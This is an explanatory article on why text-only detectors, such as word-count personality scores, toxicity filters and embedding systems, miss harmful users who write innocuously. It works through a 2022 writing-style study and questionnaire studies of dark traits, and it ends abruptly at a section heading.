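# Why text-only detectors miss harmful users who write innocuously, and what follows for moderating people

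## What does it mean to judge a user by their writing?

A text-only detector scores people using only the words they write. Online platforms use this kind of software for message-level moderation, which means deciding whether to leave up, hide or delete a single post. They can also use it for user-level moderation, which means deciding what to do about an account or the person behind it, including whether to warn, ban or report someone. A moderator can read the whole of a post, but anyone who scores a person from their text has to infer something that the text does not contain.

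### Three questions about one user

People who talk about "harmful users" often conflate three questions: whether a message is harmful, whether the user has done harm, and whether the user is the kind of person who will. The answers can differ for the same person.

Dana, an invented user, belongs to a forum for camera collectors. Her posts are courteous and well informed. One month, short of money, she advertises three lenses she does not own, takes payment for all of them and sends nothing. She has never cheated anyone before and never does again. That same month, she tells an old friend on the forum that she will murder him if he sells his Leica before she has seen it.

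The wording of Dana's adverts is harmless, and an honest seller would have written the same ones. Her remark about murder is a joke between friends, though a detector may well score it as a threat. But her conduct is harmful, because three buyers have lost their money. A personality test the year before would probably have shown nothing unusual about her disposition, and anyone who predicted a career of fraud would have been wrong. A text-only detector could easily flag Dana for the joke and miss the fraud, because she committed the fraud through innocuous writing, text with none of the features a detector treats as signs of harm.

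In the plainest sense, a "harmful user" is someone whose conduct harms others, and Dana is one by that definition. Researchers often test for something easier to measure, such as whether someone was banned or scored high on a questionnaire, so a claim that a detector "finds harmful users" means little unless you know which definition its builders used.

### Why platforms want to judge users at all

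Somebody has usually read a message by the time it is deleted, and for some harms that is too late. Roblox (2025), a game platform with more than 100 million daily users, says that grooming, in which an adult gradually wins a child's trust to exploit the child, often begins with friendly chat and shared interests. Such a conversation may not contain a single message that breaks a rule. Roblox built a system called Sentinel that keeps a running score for each user so that it can alert investigators while the messages are still subtle.

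The meaning of some messages depends on who wrote them. *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2021) gives the example "Had an accident, women can't drive it seems!" This is self-mockery if a woman writes it after denting her own car, but it is probably meant to degrade if a man writes it about a stranger. Judging users is also practical, because if a few accounts produce much of the abuse, acting on those accounts is less work than moderating their posts one by one.

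### How text becomes a score

The simplest method is to count words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a program with more than 100 built-in dictionaries, each a list of words that psychologists associate with a category such as anger or affiliation. The program compares every word of a text with these lists and reports the percentage that falls in each category. In an example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech contains 50 positive-emotion words and 10 affiliation words, so it scores 5.0% and 1.0%. LIWC's makers call it "relatively crude". For example, it counts "mad" as an anger word even in "he's mad for her". They argue that such errors seldom matter in longer texts, because a happy writer will use plenty of other happy words. They advise some scepticism about any text shorter than 25 to 50 words.

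Percentages are linguistic features, measurable properties of a text, and do not yet amount to a judgement. To get one, a researcher needs a group of people for whom the answer is already known, and fits a formula such as

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is the share of words in one category and each b is a weight. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that bring the scores closest to the known answers. If people with high psychopathy scores happened to swear more in that group, swearing would get a positive weight, and from then on every user who swears would score a little higher.

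*Tackling Online Abuse* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2019) distinguishes explicit abuse, which uses expletives, slurs or threats, from implicit abuse, which uses sarcasm, metaphor or ambiguous terms. Word lists catch explicit abuse fairly well, but they often miss misspelled words and can't detect sarcasm.

Embeddings partly solve this problem. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a word or a whole message. A program learns the numbers from large amounts of text, so that expressions people use in similar contexts get similar lists. The embeddings of "cash" and "money" are therefore close, even though a word counter treats the two words as unrelated. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

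Roblox's Sentinel compares each new chat message with two collections of past chat, one from users with long, clean records and the other from conversations that its moderators removed for endangering children. It turns the message into an embedding and measures which collection it is closer to. In Roblox's illustration, "Hey, how are you?" is closer to the safe collection and "Where are you from?" is closer to the harmful one. Many innocent people ask where someone is from, and Roblox says that one such message would not be enough to send a user to human review.

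A trained classifier learns the boundary between safe and unsafe text from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers gather thousands of texts that people have labelled safe or unsafe under a written policy. The policy itself is not part of the training data, so the classifier learns whatever distinguishes the two groups, which may not be what the policy was meant to capture. The best-known example is Perspective API, which gives each text a toxicity score. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". A score of 0.8 means that about eight readers in ten would call the comment toxic. The score does not measure how severe the comment is or estimate the writer's character. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*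 gives December 31, 2026 as the tool's last day.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can judge text without labelled examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a text and returns a verdict with its reasoning, so moderators can change a rule just by rewriting the policy. This method is slow and expensive across a whole platform, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out the content worth a closer look.

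The same models can estimate personality. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes two methods: asking a general model directly, or first training it further on posts by people whose traits are known. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) used the direct method in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*. In their basic prompt, they name a trait and ask for a 1 if the text expresses it and a 0 if not. The prompt also includes the sentence "You are evaluating the content of the text, not the person." But they compared the answers with labels based on the author's own trait scores, so a model that followed the prompt correctly would be marked wrong on a gloomy post by a cheerful person.

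### From messages to a user

Most of these methods score one text at a time, but a user may have written thousands. We can combine everything a person has written into a single document and score that, which suits methods that count words because word percentages are steadier in longer texts. We can also score each text separately and then combine the scores, but the rule used to combine them is surprisingly important.

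Suppose Ben sends 100 messages, of which 97 score 0.05 for risk and three score 0.90. Carla also sends 100, half scoring 0.06 and half 0.10. Ben's average is 0.076 and Carla's is 0.080, so averaging ranks Carla as riskier. Counting the share of bad messages does not help much either. Mishra and colleagues describe a scheme for commenters on a Greek news site that marked users red if at least 66% of their comments were abusive, yellow between 33% and 66%, and green below that, leaving people with fewer than ten comments unclassified. If Ben's three high-scoring messages counted as abusive, his share would be 3% and the scheme would mark him green.

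Roblox deals with this by measuring skewness, which is how lopsided a set of scores is. To compute it, one subtracts the average from each score, divides by the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average), cubes the results and averages them. Cubing gives rare, extreme values much more weight. Carla's skewness is 0 and Ben's is about 5.5. Roblox also corrects for volume, so that users do not look dangerous merely because they send more messages. ROOST, an organisation that distributes open safety tools, describes the current version of Sentinel as adding up weak signals over a rolling window of a user's recent messages and passing the pattern to a safety team. This works only if the messages contain some signals, and Dana's adverts would contribute none.

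### Personality, and how psychologists measure it

Psychologists mostly use questionnaires to assess a person's disposition. The standard model, the Big Five, describes people by their levels of five traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (organisation and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and assertiveness), agreeableness (empathy and cooperativeness) and neuroticism (emotional instability).

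Soto and John's *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* prints a widely used questionnaire in full. It has 60 short statements, twelve for each trait, and people rate how well each one describes them from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). For agreeableness, a 5 on "Is polite, courteous to others" counts as 5. "Starts arguments with others" is scored in reverse, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6 and a 4 becomes a 2. A person's score for each trait is the average of its twelve items. Half of each trait's statements are scored in reverse, so someone who agrees strongly with everything gets a middle score. Versions with 30 and 15 statements exist, but Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, the questionnaire's official page, recommends the full one for most studies because it is more reliable.

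None of the Big Five traits measures harmfulness. A disagreeable person may be curt and suspicious without ever injuring anyone. Researchers interested in harm therefore often turn to the dark traits. *Short Dark Tetrad* (Dębski, Pałczyński and colleagues, 2026) describes Machiavellianism as a strategic, cynical and manipulative approach to other people; narcissism as entitlement, grandiosity and a desire for admiration; and psychopathy as a mix of impulsivity, callousness and weak remorse. These three make up the Dark Triad, and adding sadism, the tendency to take pleasure in others' suffering, makes it a tetrad. The traits are "subclinical", meaning that they vary across the ordinary population and a high score is not a diagnosis, and many high scorers function well.

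The Short Dark Tetrad has 28 statements, seven per trait. *Troll story*, a study of online trolling, used the older 27-statement Short Dark Triad and a separate sadism scale.

 

The statements describe behaviour that varies widely in how visible it would be. "People often say I'm out of control" belongs to the psychopathy scale and "Just for kicks, I've said mean things on social media" to sadism. The Machiavellianism scale includes "Flattery is a good way to get people on your side" and "Keep a low profile if you want to get your way", and a person who lives by those two may write very pleasant messages. The answers are also self-descriptions, and Dębski and colleagues note that people are reluctant to endorse openly cruel statements, so a low score can reflect tact as well as kindness.

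### How to tell whether a detector works

Testing a detector requires ground truth, the label that testers accept as the right answer. The choice of label determines what the test measures. It can be a human rating of posts, which assesses messages, a questionnaire score, which assesses disposition, or a ban, which comes closest to assessing conduct. But bans cover only the people moderators caught, and some are mistakes.

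An invented example makes the remaining terms easier to follow. A forum has 1,000 users, and a thorough investigation has established that 20 of them defraud others. A detector flags 64 users, of whom 15 are fraudsters and 49 are not.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The label that testers check the detector against | The investigation's finding on each user |
| Miss (false negative) | A harmful user the detector does not flag | 5 fraudsters go unflagged |
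| False alarm (false positive) | A harmless user the detector flags | 49 honest users |
| Base rate | The share of all users who are harmful | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |
| Sensitivity | The share of harmful users who are flagged | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| Specificity | The share of harmless users who are not flagged | 931 of 980, or 95% |
| Precision | The share of flagged users who are harmful | 15 of 64, or about 23% |
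| AUC | The chance that a random harmful user scores above a random harmless one; 50% is guessing | At 80%, the fraudster scores higher in 80 of 100 such pairs |
| Correlation | How closely two scores rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 | At 0.3, about 60% of people in the top half on one score are in the top half on the other, against 50% by chance |

The correlation example assumes both scores follow a bell curve. Correlation suits traits, which come in degrees, while the other measures suit yes-or-no labels.

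Sensitivity and specificity depend on where the operator sets the cut-off, the score above which the detector flags someone. Suppose the forum lowers it and now catches 18 of the 20 fraudsters, but also flags 196 honest users. Sensitivity rises to 90%, specificity falls to 80%, and precision drops to about 8%. The AUC does not change, because it summarises the ranking of users across all possible cut-offs, but a company that wants to ban people has to pick one.

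## How does a writing-style detector work, and which harmful users did it miss?

In *Relationship Between Online Harmful Behaviors and Social Network Message Writing Style*, Sanchez Viera and Khoury (2022) scored nearly 2,500 Twitter and Reddit users from word counts alone, a method simple enough to examine completely. They wanted to direct moderators to the people most likely to post something harmful, so that moderators wouldn't have to watch a whole network. The method worked to a degree, but some of the users with the worst records got unremarkable scores.

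Two detectors use the same word counts. One estimates personality and treats high scores on the dark traits as a warning sign. The other directly estimates what share of a user's messages are harmful.

### From word counts to a personality score

Researchers normally have to give people questionnaires to find out which words go with which traits. Sanchez Viera and Khoury took this information from an earlier study, *Predicting Dark Triad Personality Traits from Twitter Usage and a Linguistic Analysis of Tweets* (2012). In that study, Chris Sumner and three colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to 3,000 volunteers, ran the volunteers' tweets through LIWC, and calculated how strongly each word category correlated with each of eight traits (the Big Five and the Dark Triad). Sanchez Viera and Khoury used those correlations as weights to estimate traits from the tweets of people who had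 never answered a questionnaire.

Both studies used the 2007 version of LIWC. Its dictionary holds almost 4,500 words and word stems, according to *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2007* by Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues. The stem "hungr", for example, matches "hungry", "hungrier" and "hungriest".

The first of the calculation's three steps is to take LIWC's usual measure, the percentage of all the user's words in each category. Dividing by the number of messages instead would favour people who split one long thought into several short tweets.

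The second step puts all the categories on the same scale. Personal pronouns make up about 10.7% of the words in the blogs that Pennebaker and colleagues analysed, and words about death about 0.15%. If we simply added up percentages, pronouns would decide everyone's personality. So the user with the lowest share in a category gets 0, the user with the highest gets 1, and everyone else falls in between:

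Norm(x) = (x − min) / (max − min)

The third step multiplies each rescaled share by its weight and adds up the results. For trait i and user u, with the sum running over every word category f, the score is

P(i,u) = Σ w(i,f) × Norm(count(u,f) / words(u))

where w(i,f) is the correlation between category f and trait i in Sumner's data.

These weights are tiny. "We" words (we, us, our) have a correlation of −0.071 with psychopathy, and perceptual words such as "heard" and "feeling" have a correlation of −0.092. They account for about 0.5% and 0.8% of the variance in psychopathy (the squares of the correlations). About 53% of people who use perceptual words more than average will be below average in psychopathy, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The method relies on combining many such weak correlations into something useful.

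Two invented users illustrate the formula. Greg swears about his car, his printer and the weather. Helen never swears, and mostly describes things she and her friends have seen and done together. Sanchez Viera and Khoury report that swearing had the strongest positive correlation with psychopathy in Sumner's data but do not give the figure, so the 0.150 weight below is made up, as are the ranges. The other two weights are real.

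| Word category (lowest to highest share among all users) | Weight for psychopathy | Greg's share, rescaled | Greg's points | Helen's share, rescaled | Helen's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swear words (0% to 3%) | +0.150 | 1.5% → 0.50 | +0.075 | 0% → 0 | 0 |
| "We" words (0% to 2.5%) | −0.071 | 0% → 0 | 0 | 1.5% → 0.60 | −0.043 |
| Perceptual words (1% to 5%) | −0.092 | 2% → 0.25 | −0.023 | 3% → 0.50 | −0.046 |
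| Total | | | +0.052 | | −0.089 |

Greg scores as more psychopathic than Helen, and swearing accounts for about half of the gap. The scores don't depend on what either of them has done to anyone. Dana, the courteous fraudster, would score much like Helen.

Because of the rescaling, a user's score can change even when they write nothing new. Suppose someone joins the sample and 15% of their words are swear words. Greg's 1.5% is now a tenth of the maximum instead of half, so his points for swearing drop from 0.075 to 0.015 and his total falls to −0.008. The scores therefore only make sense as comparisons within one group of users, and a few extreme users can shift everyone else's scores.

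Another weakness is that LIWC's categories overlap. Every anger word also counts as a negative-emotion word and as an emotion word, so one "hate" can add to three terms of the sum. Fitting all the weights together would account for this overlap, but the formula uses correlations measured one category at a time, so it can count the same evidence more than once.

### What counted as harm

Sanchez Viera and Khoury tried the formula on about 850 randomly chosen Twitter users with public profiles, who all wrote in English and had 350 to 400 tweets each. They then tried it on 1,634 Reddit users with at least 40 posts each.

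For ground truth, the researchers used Community Sift, a commercial filter that scores messages by spotting and weighting keywords. Two Hat Security, which made the filter, helped fund the research and gave them free access. (Microsoft now sells it, and Microsoft's *Filter out the negative, build on the positive* describes an AI-powered service, so the current product may behave quite differently.) The filter rated each message from 0 to 7. Levels 0 to 3 ran from "super-safe" to "questionable" and levels 5 to 7 from "mild" to "severe". Level 4 was for messages the filter could not rate, usually gibberish, and the researchers ignored these messages when they compared trait groups.

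The study defines a user's harm level as the share of their messages that Community Sift rates at risk levels 5 to 7, so a "harmful user" is someone with a high share of such messages. Nobody checked whether the messages hurt anyone. The study covered five kinds of risk: general risk, bullying, fighting, vulgarity and sexting. At least the last two are often harmless between willing adults.

For each trait, they compared outliers (people with unusually high or low scores) with everyone else by the share of each group's messages that were risky.

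| Trait | Twitter: low scorers | Twitter: ordinary | Twitter: high scorers | Reddit: low scorers | Reddit: ordinary | Reddit: high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 2.0% | 8.4% | 16.5% | 6.3% | 9.5% | 12.4% |
| Machiavellianism | 4.4% | 8.4% | 20.4% | 6.5% | 9.5% | 13.5% |
| Psychopathy | 4.3% | 8.4% | 17.5% | 4.1% | 8.5% | 14.4% |
| Agreeableness | 15.5% | 8.4% | 5.5% | 13.5% | 9.5% | 6.4% |
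| Conscientiousness | 30.3% | 8.4% | 6.5% | 13.5% | 9.5% | 6.4% |

On both platforms, people with high dark-trait scores wrote more risky messages, and so did people with low scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Openness and extraversion made little difference. The gaps were narrower on Reddit, where the most striking Twitter figure, 30.3% for users low in conscientiousness, fell to 13.5%. Even among the Twitter users who scored highest for psychopathy, more than four messages in five were safe.

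The researchers also compared r/DIY, a friendly Reddit forum for home projects, with r/The_Donald, a political forum that Reddit later shut down for racism, violence and harassment. Users with unusually high psychopathy scores wrote risky messages 6.2% of the time in r/DIY, while users with *ordinary* scores did so 9.4% of the time in r/The_Donald. A moderator guessing how many risky messages someone posts would have learned more here from the forum than from the person's supposed psychopathy.

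### How much writing the score needs

A detector that needs 400 tweets is little use to a moderator, because a harmful user will probably have done the damage long before then. Sanchez Viera and Khoury therefore treated each person's score at 400 tweets as correct and checked how closely scores from only their first tweets matched it. Depending on the trait, the correlation was 0.12 to 0.23 with one tweet, 0.60 to 0.75 with 25, and 0.81 to 0.91 with 100. Tweets beyond that added little. They concluded that 100 tweets, or about 1,350 words, give "a very good idea" of someone's personality.

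This result is weaker than it looks because the first 100 tweets make up a quarter of the 400 they are compared with. Even if people had no consistent style and every tweet were random noise, the correlation would be about 0.5. Comparing the first 100 tweets with the other 300 would be fairer. The paper does not include that comparison, but we can estimate it from the published figures by assuming that each tweet reflects a stable personal style plus independent noise. That gives correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.84. So people's word habits are fairly stable, though less so than they appear from the published correlations.

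The more serious problem is that a stable result can still be wrong. The experiment showed that 100 tweets are enough to predict the result the formula will give for a person after 400, but it did not show whether that result is accurate.

### Estimating harm directly

The second detector leaves personality out. Sanchez Viera and Khoury trained regression algorithms, which fit a formula to known answers, to estimate each user's harm level from the 46 LIWC measures. They trained the algorithms on the 850 Twitter users and tested them on the 1,634 Reddit users. This is a fairly demanding test, because a formula that fit only the quirks of Twitter would do badly on Reddit.

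Harm levels are shares, so they must lie between 0 and 1, but a regression can produce any number. The researchers therefore applied the logit function, log(x / (1 − x)), which converts shares to a scale with no upper or lower limit. A harm level of 10% becomes about −2.2, and one of 50% becomes 0. After fitting, they converted the estimates back into shares. They also included squares, cubes and products of the word measures, so that two kinds of word could count for more together than separately. With 46 measures, a full formula of this kind has more than 18,000 terms, far more than the number of users in the training data, so the algorithms have to keep most of the weights very small.

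The five algorithms tested gave similar results. The best was Bayesian ridge regression, whose predictions correlated at 0.52 with the Community Sift harm levels and had a mean squared error of 0.0023.

A correlation of 0.52 means the word measures account for about 27% (0.52 squared) of the variance in harm levels between users. If both sets of numbers followed a bell curve, about two thirds of the users the detector placed in the more harmful half would belong there.

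The detector's typical error is close to 5 percentage points. Sanchez Viera and Khoury describe its mean squared error, which was below 0.003, as less than 1% of the harm level. This understates the error because the figure is an average of squared errors, and its square root is about 0.048. Ordinary Reddit users had harm levels of around 10%, so an estimate of 10% could easily belong to someone at 5% or 15%. The two published figures also imply that ignoring the text and giving every user the average harm level would have produced a typical error below 6 points, so the text improved the estimates only slightly.

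Sexual words and swear words raised the estimated harm level most, and words for positive emotions, such as "love" and "happy", lowered it most. That makes sense because vulgarity and sexting are two of the five kinds of risk counted. It also means the detector partly learned that people who use rude words write messages that a filter flags as rude. Microsoft's *GDC 2024* (2024), an article about the same filter, distinguishes toxicity from vulgarity.

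The word measures and the harm levels came from the same messages, so the detector estimated how many of the messages it had just processed were risky. Sanchez Viera and Khoury therefore overstate the result when they write in their abstract that they can "predict which users will engage in harmful behaviors". To test a forecast, we would have to score people on their messages up to some date and then count the risky ones they wrote afterwards.

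### The harmful users with ordinary scores

Sanchez Viera and Khoury then ranked the Reddit users by harm level and marked everyone with an unusually high score on a dark trait. Many of the marked users had high harm levels, as expected. But some users with the highest harm levels had no high dark-trait score, and the regression missed them too.

The researchers explain that these users "use ordinary language" and that none of their word measures stands out. Community Sift had caught them because it classified messages they had written as harmful, but the two detectors used only word percentages. The researchers write that any method that relies on linguistic features alone can give a low score to someone who writes innocuously, whether by accident or on purpose.

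Someone can write many messages that one keyword system rates as risky and still look ordinary to another. Suppose a Reddit user has written 40 posts of 37 words each, the average length in the study, for a total of 1,480 words. Eight of the posts are nasty, giving a harm level of 20%, about twice the usual. If each nasty post contains one anger word and the other 32 contain none, anger words make up 0.54% of what this person has written. The average in the blogs that Pennebaker and colleagues analysed was 0.76%, so this user looks calmer than the typical blogger. Community Sift rates each message separately, so a single word can be enough for it to rate a post as risky, while the detectors measure how often such words appear across everything the person has written.

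The other likely cause is LIWC's vocabulary. In the Twitter sample, Community Sift recognised about 44,000 distinct words that LIWC did not. If a user's favourite insults are among them, LIWC counts each insult in the total number of words but not in any category, so the more the user insults people, the lower their percentages in LIWC's categories.

So "ordinary language" here means language that is ordinary by LIWC's measures. Other people may have found the messages quite unpleasant.

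The two detectors also can't make up for each other's misses, because both start from the same LIWC counts, and a user whose counts are unremarkable will tend to get past both. Two harmless ratings for the same user are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to two. In the study, people with high dark-trait scores were more concentrated at the top of the regression's ranking than at the top of Community Sift's, as we'd expect from two formulas that use the same numbers.

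The researchers expected the regression's rankings to be most reliable at the extremes, because users in the middle have similar harm levels and a small error can move a person a long way up or down. This is reasonable on average, but these users should have been at the top of the ranking, where a moderator most needs it to be right.

Sanchez Viera and Khoury warn moderators against acting pre-emptively on a score, because they may punish innocent people. They would rather moderators used the scores to decide whom to watch. That is kinder to Greg, but it doesn't help moderators find the harmful users the detector misses. It could even make those users harder to find, because a team that spends more time watching high scorers has less time for everyone else, including harmful users with ordinary scores.

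### Who was missing from the test

The personality scores have never faced a direct test. Sanchez Viera and Khoury did not give any of their users a questionnaire, and they leave that to future work. They say plainly that the method does not accurately measure anyone's actual personality, only how similar a person's writing is to that of people with a given trait. (Studies that did use questionnaires are the subject of the next section.)

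They were surprised to find high Machiavellianism and psychopathy scores in a random sample of Twitter users. Those users may really have had high levels of both traits, or the scores may have been high because of the formula. It has no natural zero, and a trait whose weights are mostly positive will produce high totals for everybody. Without questionnaires, we can't tell these explanations apart.

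A deeper problem is that the harm labels also came from a text filter. The study compared two assessments of the same text and did not use any information about what people had actually done. This affects all four possible outcomes.

| | Community Sift rates many messages as risky | Community Sift rates the messages as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Detector gives a high score | Counts as a success, even if the user just swears a lot among friends | Counts as a false alarm, even if the user really is harmful |
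| Detector gives a low score | Counts as a miss | Counts as correct, even if the user really is harmful |

The misses that Sanchez Viera and Khoury found are all in the bottom left. The detectors classed these users as innocuous, and they were noticed only because the filter flagged them. Dana belongs in the bottom right. Neither system would have flagged her adverts, so the study would have recorded her as a harmless user whom the detector had correctly left alone. Nobody can work out from this data how many people like her were in the sample. There might have been none, or more than the misses the researchers could see.

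Sanchez Viera and Khoury did consider whether Community Sift and LIWC might simply be picking out the same words. Their Twitter sample contained 191,097 distinct tokens, meaning words and other strings of characters. Community Sift recognised 53,757 of them and LIWC 17,460, but only 9,783 were on both lists. For 34% of the shared words, one system treated the word as a bad sign and the other as a good one. From this they conclude that each system does most of its ranking with words that the other ignores.

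That does not follow for LIWC. The 9,783 shared words are only 18% of Community Sift's list, but they are 56% of the words LIWC recognised, and the two systems agreed on about two thirds of the shared words. These figures also count distinct words, so a common swear word and a rare medical term each count once, however often people use them.

They make a better argument with two further experiments. In one, they deleted every word from the tweets that Community Sift considered risky or only mostly safe, then calculated the personality scores from what was left. In the other, they dropped the five LIWC categories with the most risky words: anger, swearing, sex, the body and biological processes. Both times, people with high dark-trait scores still wrote more risky messages, though the percentages changed a little. This is good evidence that the detector does more than spot swear words. Even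 the bland parts of someone's writing seem to be weakly related to how they behave in the rest of it.

But the experiments don't help with Dana, because they test whether the two systems react to the same words, and in her case neither has anything to react to. Two systems with completely different word lists could still both miss a polite fraudster.

No published figure shows how much harmful text the study's version of Community Sift missed. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of its competitors on messages that people had labelled as hateful or not. On a collection of mostly explicit comments, Perspective API missed 21% of the hateful ones and Amazon's filter missed 8%. On a collection of real posts with implicit hate, they missed 55% and 25%. On a third collection, also implicit but partly machine-written, they missed 75% and 52%. If Community Sift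 behaved at all similarly, the harm levels in the 2022 study were too low for users who avoid crude words, and the detectors' low scores for those users would have been counted as correct.

A careful reader can find signs of hate speech in the text itself, but a single grooming message often shows no sign of grooming. The labels in the 2022 study came from rating messages one at a time. Microsoft has since been working on tools that follow a whole conversation to find the point where it starts to become grooming.

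Researchers commonly test one text measure against another. Hartmann and colleagues note that researchers often use Perspective API's scores as a form of ground truth for judging whole platforms and communities. In the neighbouring field of measuring social concepts with embeddings, *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) checked 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 for any test against an outcome outside the text. One paper had a proper test, three had a partial one and thirteen had none.

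Research on mental health gives some idea of what such a test might show, because a doctor's diagnosis provides the outside answer. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) describes an experiment with models that classify people's mental health from social media. The researchers trained the models on three substitutes for a diagnosis, all signals from people's online behaviour. The models did well when tested against the same kind of signal, but poorly on patients whom clinicians had diagnosed. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on the writing-style detector, for example by comparing its scores with confirmed cases of fraud or grooming. The correlation of 0.52 therefore measures only how well one text-based system predicts another's output, and it would probably be lower for harm that people commit politely.

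## How much of a person's character shows in their language?

Several teams have compared people's writing with questionnaires that the same people filled in, which Sanchez Viera and Khoury left to future work. In most of these studies, what people post of their own accord reveals only a little about their personality and almost nothing about the dark traits. Researchers have had better results when people talk about themselves for a personality assessment, or when a model is trained on questionnaire scores, but platforms can rarely do either.

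### Dark traits in 57,000 Reddit comments

Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity*, tested the dark traits directly. They recruited American Reddit users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, and asked permission to download their comments. After dropping people who had written too little or answered carelessly, they had 114 users and 56,892 comments, about 500 per person.

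The participants answered a 42-statement questionnaire that divides the dark traits a little differently from the Dark Triad. It measures successful psychopathy (calculated manipulation with little remorse), grandiose entitlement, sadistic cruelty, and entitlement rage (anger at not getting the recognition one feels one deserves). A fifth scale measured how often they had trolled strangers in the past five years. Single questions covered how often they made uncivil comments online and how often they were the target of them.

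Cerulli and colleagues measured the comments in 219 ways, including Perspective API's toxicity scores, LIWC's word categories, emotion and irony, then cut the list to 154 by removing near-duplicates. Testing each of these against five scales meant 770 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 38 of them would look significant by chance even if personality had nothing to do with language. The researchers therefore used statistical corrections, which require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

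After correction, none of the five scales was significantly linked to toxicity or to any other language feature. (The study measures harm by Perspective API's rating of the comments, which covers rudeness and hostility but not fraud or grooming.) However, users who said they were often uncivil did write more toxic comments, and their language was more negative and more moralising. People seem to know roughly how they behave online, and software can detect it. Users who said they were often the target of incivility also wrote more toxic comments, so a detector of hostile language will probably flag some people who are answering back.

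People who scored higher on successful psychopathy or trolling were more likely to say they were uncivil, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.37. But the scores and the reports of incivility both came from people's own answers in the same sitting, and someone willing to admit to manipulating people may also be more willing to admit to being rude.

The main weakness of the study is its size. With 114 people, the main tests had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was at least 0.31 to 0.34. A true correlation of 0.2 would have been detected at most about a third of the time. The correlation between perceptual words and psychopathy in Sumner's Twitter data was −0.09, and it takes nearly 1,000 people to detect one that small reliably, even in a single test. Few participants had extreme scores, especially for sadistic cruelty, where most were close to the bottom of the scale. The results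 are good evidence against a strong link between dark traits and language, but a weak link is still quite possible.

Cerulli and colleagues also tested three formulas, devised by Borghi and Ratcharak, that estimate the Dark Triad from LIWC counts using hand-picked combinations of categories. No estimate correlated significantly with any of the questionnaire scales after correction. The psychopathy formula correlated at −0.03 with successful psychopathy, and the narcissism formula at −0.04 with grandiose entitlement. The highest correlation was about 0.2, between the Machiavellianism formula and entitlement rage. Some of this mismatch arises because the psychopathy formula is meant to identify impulsive, antisocial people, while the questionnaire scale is meant to identify controlled ones. Even so, a moderator who used these formulas to find people with dark traits would have done little better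 than chance in this group.

### Abuse on request

Most Reddit comments are harmless, so perhaps dark traits show only when people are being nasty. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Too good to be true?*, van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill (2020) asked 789 British adults to write two texts each, one about their current thoughts and feelings and another attacking the politician they liked least, as offensively as they wanted. The texts averaged about 120 words. The participants then filled in a Dark Triad questionnaire and another covering six broader traits.

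The researchers compared nine traits with 89 LIWC categories. The largest significant correlation in either kind of text was 0.20. Only one significant correlation involved a dark trait. People with higher psychopathy scores used slightly more sexual words in their abusive texts (0.15). Narcissism and Machiavellianism were not significantly linked to any category, even in the abusive texts.

Van der Vegt and colleagues then tried to predict each person's scores from the texts, using several sets of features, including word pairs, LIWC categories and BERT, an early language model. A baseline model that used only the number of words each person had written often beat the others. The predictions for the six broader traits were off by about 17% on average, which is less impressive than it sounds because most people score near the middle of a personality scale, so even an uninformed guess is seldom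 far off. In an easier task, sorting people into the high or low half on each trait, the best accuracy was 63%, against 50% for guessing. The word-count baseline was never the most accurate model in this task.

These texts were short, and longer ones might have given better predictions. But the Reddit users in the later study had written about 500 comments each, and the dark traits still did not show in their language.

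Van der Vegt and colleagues were worried because threat assessors had already begun to use this kind of profiling. The Profile Risk Assessment Tool, for example, builds a personality profile of whoever wrote a violent message. If the profile is wrong, investigators may arrest an innocent person or overlook the real writer. The researchers also point out that a statistically significant correlation can be useless for prediction. One of their examples is Sumner's Twitter study, which found correlations between word categories and traits but predicted the traits poorly. Sanchez Viera and Khoury used those correlations as weights.

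### Why the writing-style detector seemed to work

Sanchez Viera and Khoury found that users with high dark-trait scores wrote far more risky messages than others, which seems to contradict the findings above. The most likely explanation is that the studies measured traits differently. Cerulli and colleagues measured traits with a questionnaire and toxicity from comments. Sanchez Viera and Khoury computed both traits and harm from the same messages, so anything that affected a person's wording could change both scores.

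Greg's swearing, for example, raises both his psychopathy score and the share of his messages that a filter rates as risky. Among people who swear different amounts, the two numbers would be correlated even if swearing had no connection with psychopathy.

Sanchez Viera and Khoury did still find the link after deleting the risky words, so swearing can't be the whole explanation. But wording also depends on topic, mood and company. Someone who spends every evening in an angry political forum will probably write more insults and fewer cheerful sentences about what "we" did at the weekend, whatever their personality. Deleting the insults wouldn't remove the rest of the forum's style from their writing.

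The Reddit study fits this account because users' language matched their self-reported behavior but not their traits. The writing-style detector may largely be labeling coarse or hostile writing as psychopathy. Such writing can be worth a moderator's attention, but a toxicity filter detects it more directly.

The two studies also defined the dark traits differently, and Cerulli and colleagues could have missed a weak link, so the studies may disagree less than they appear to.

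### The same answer every time

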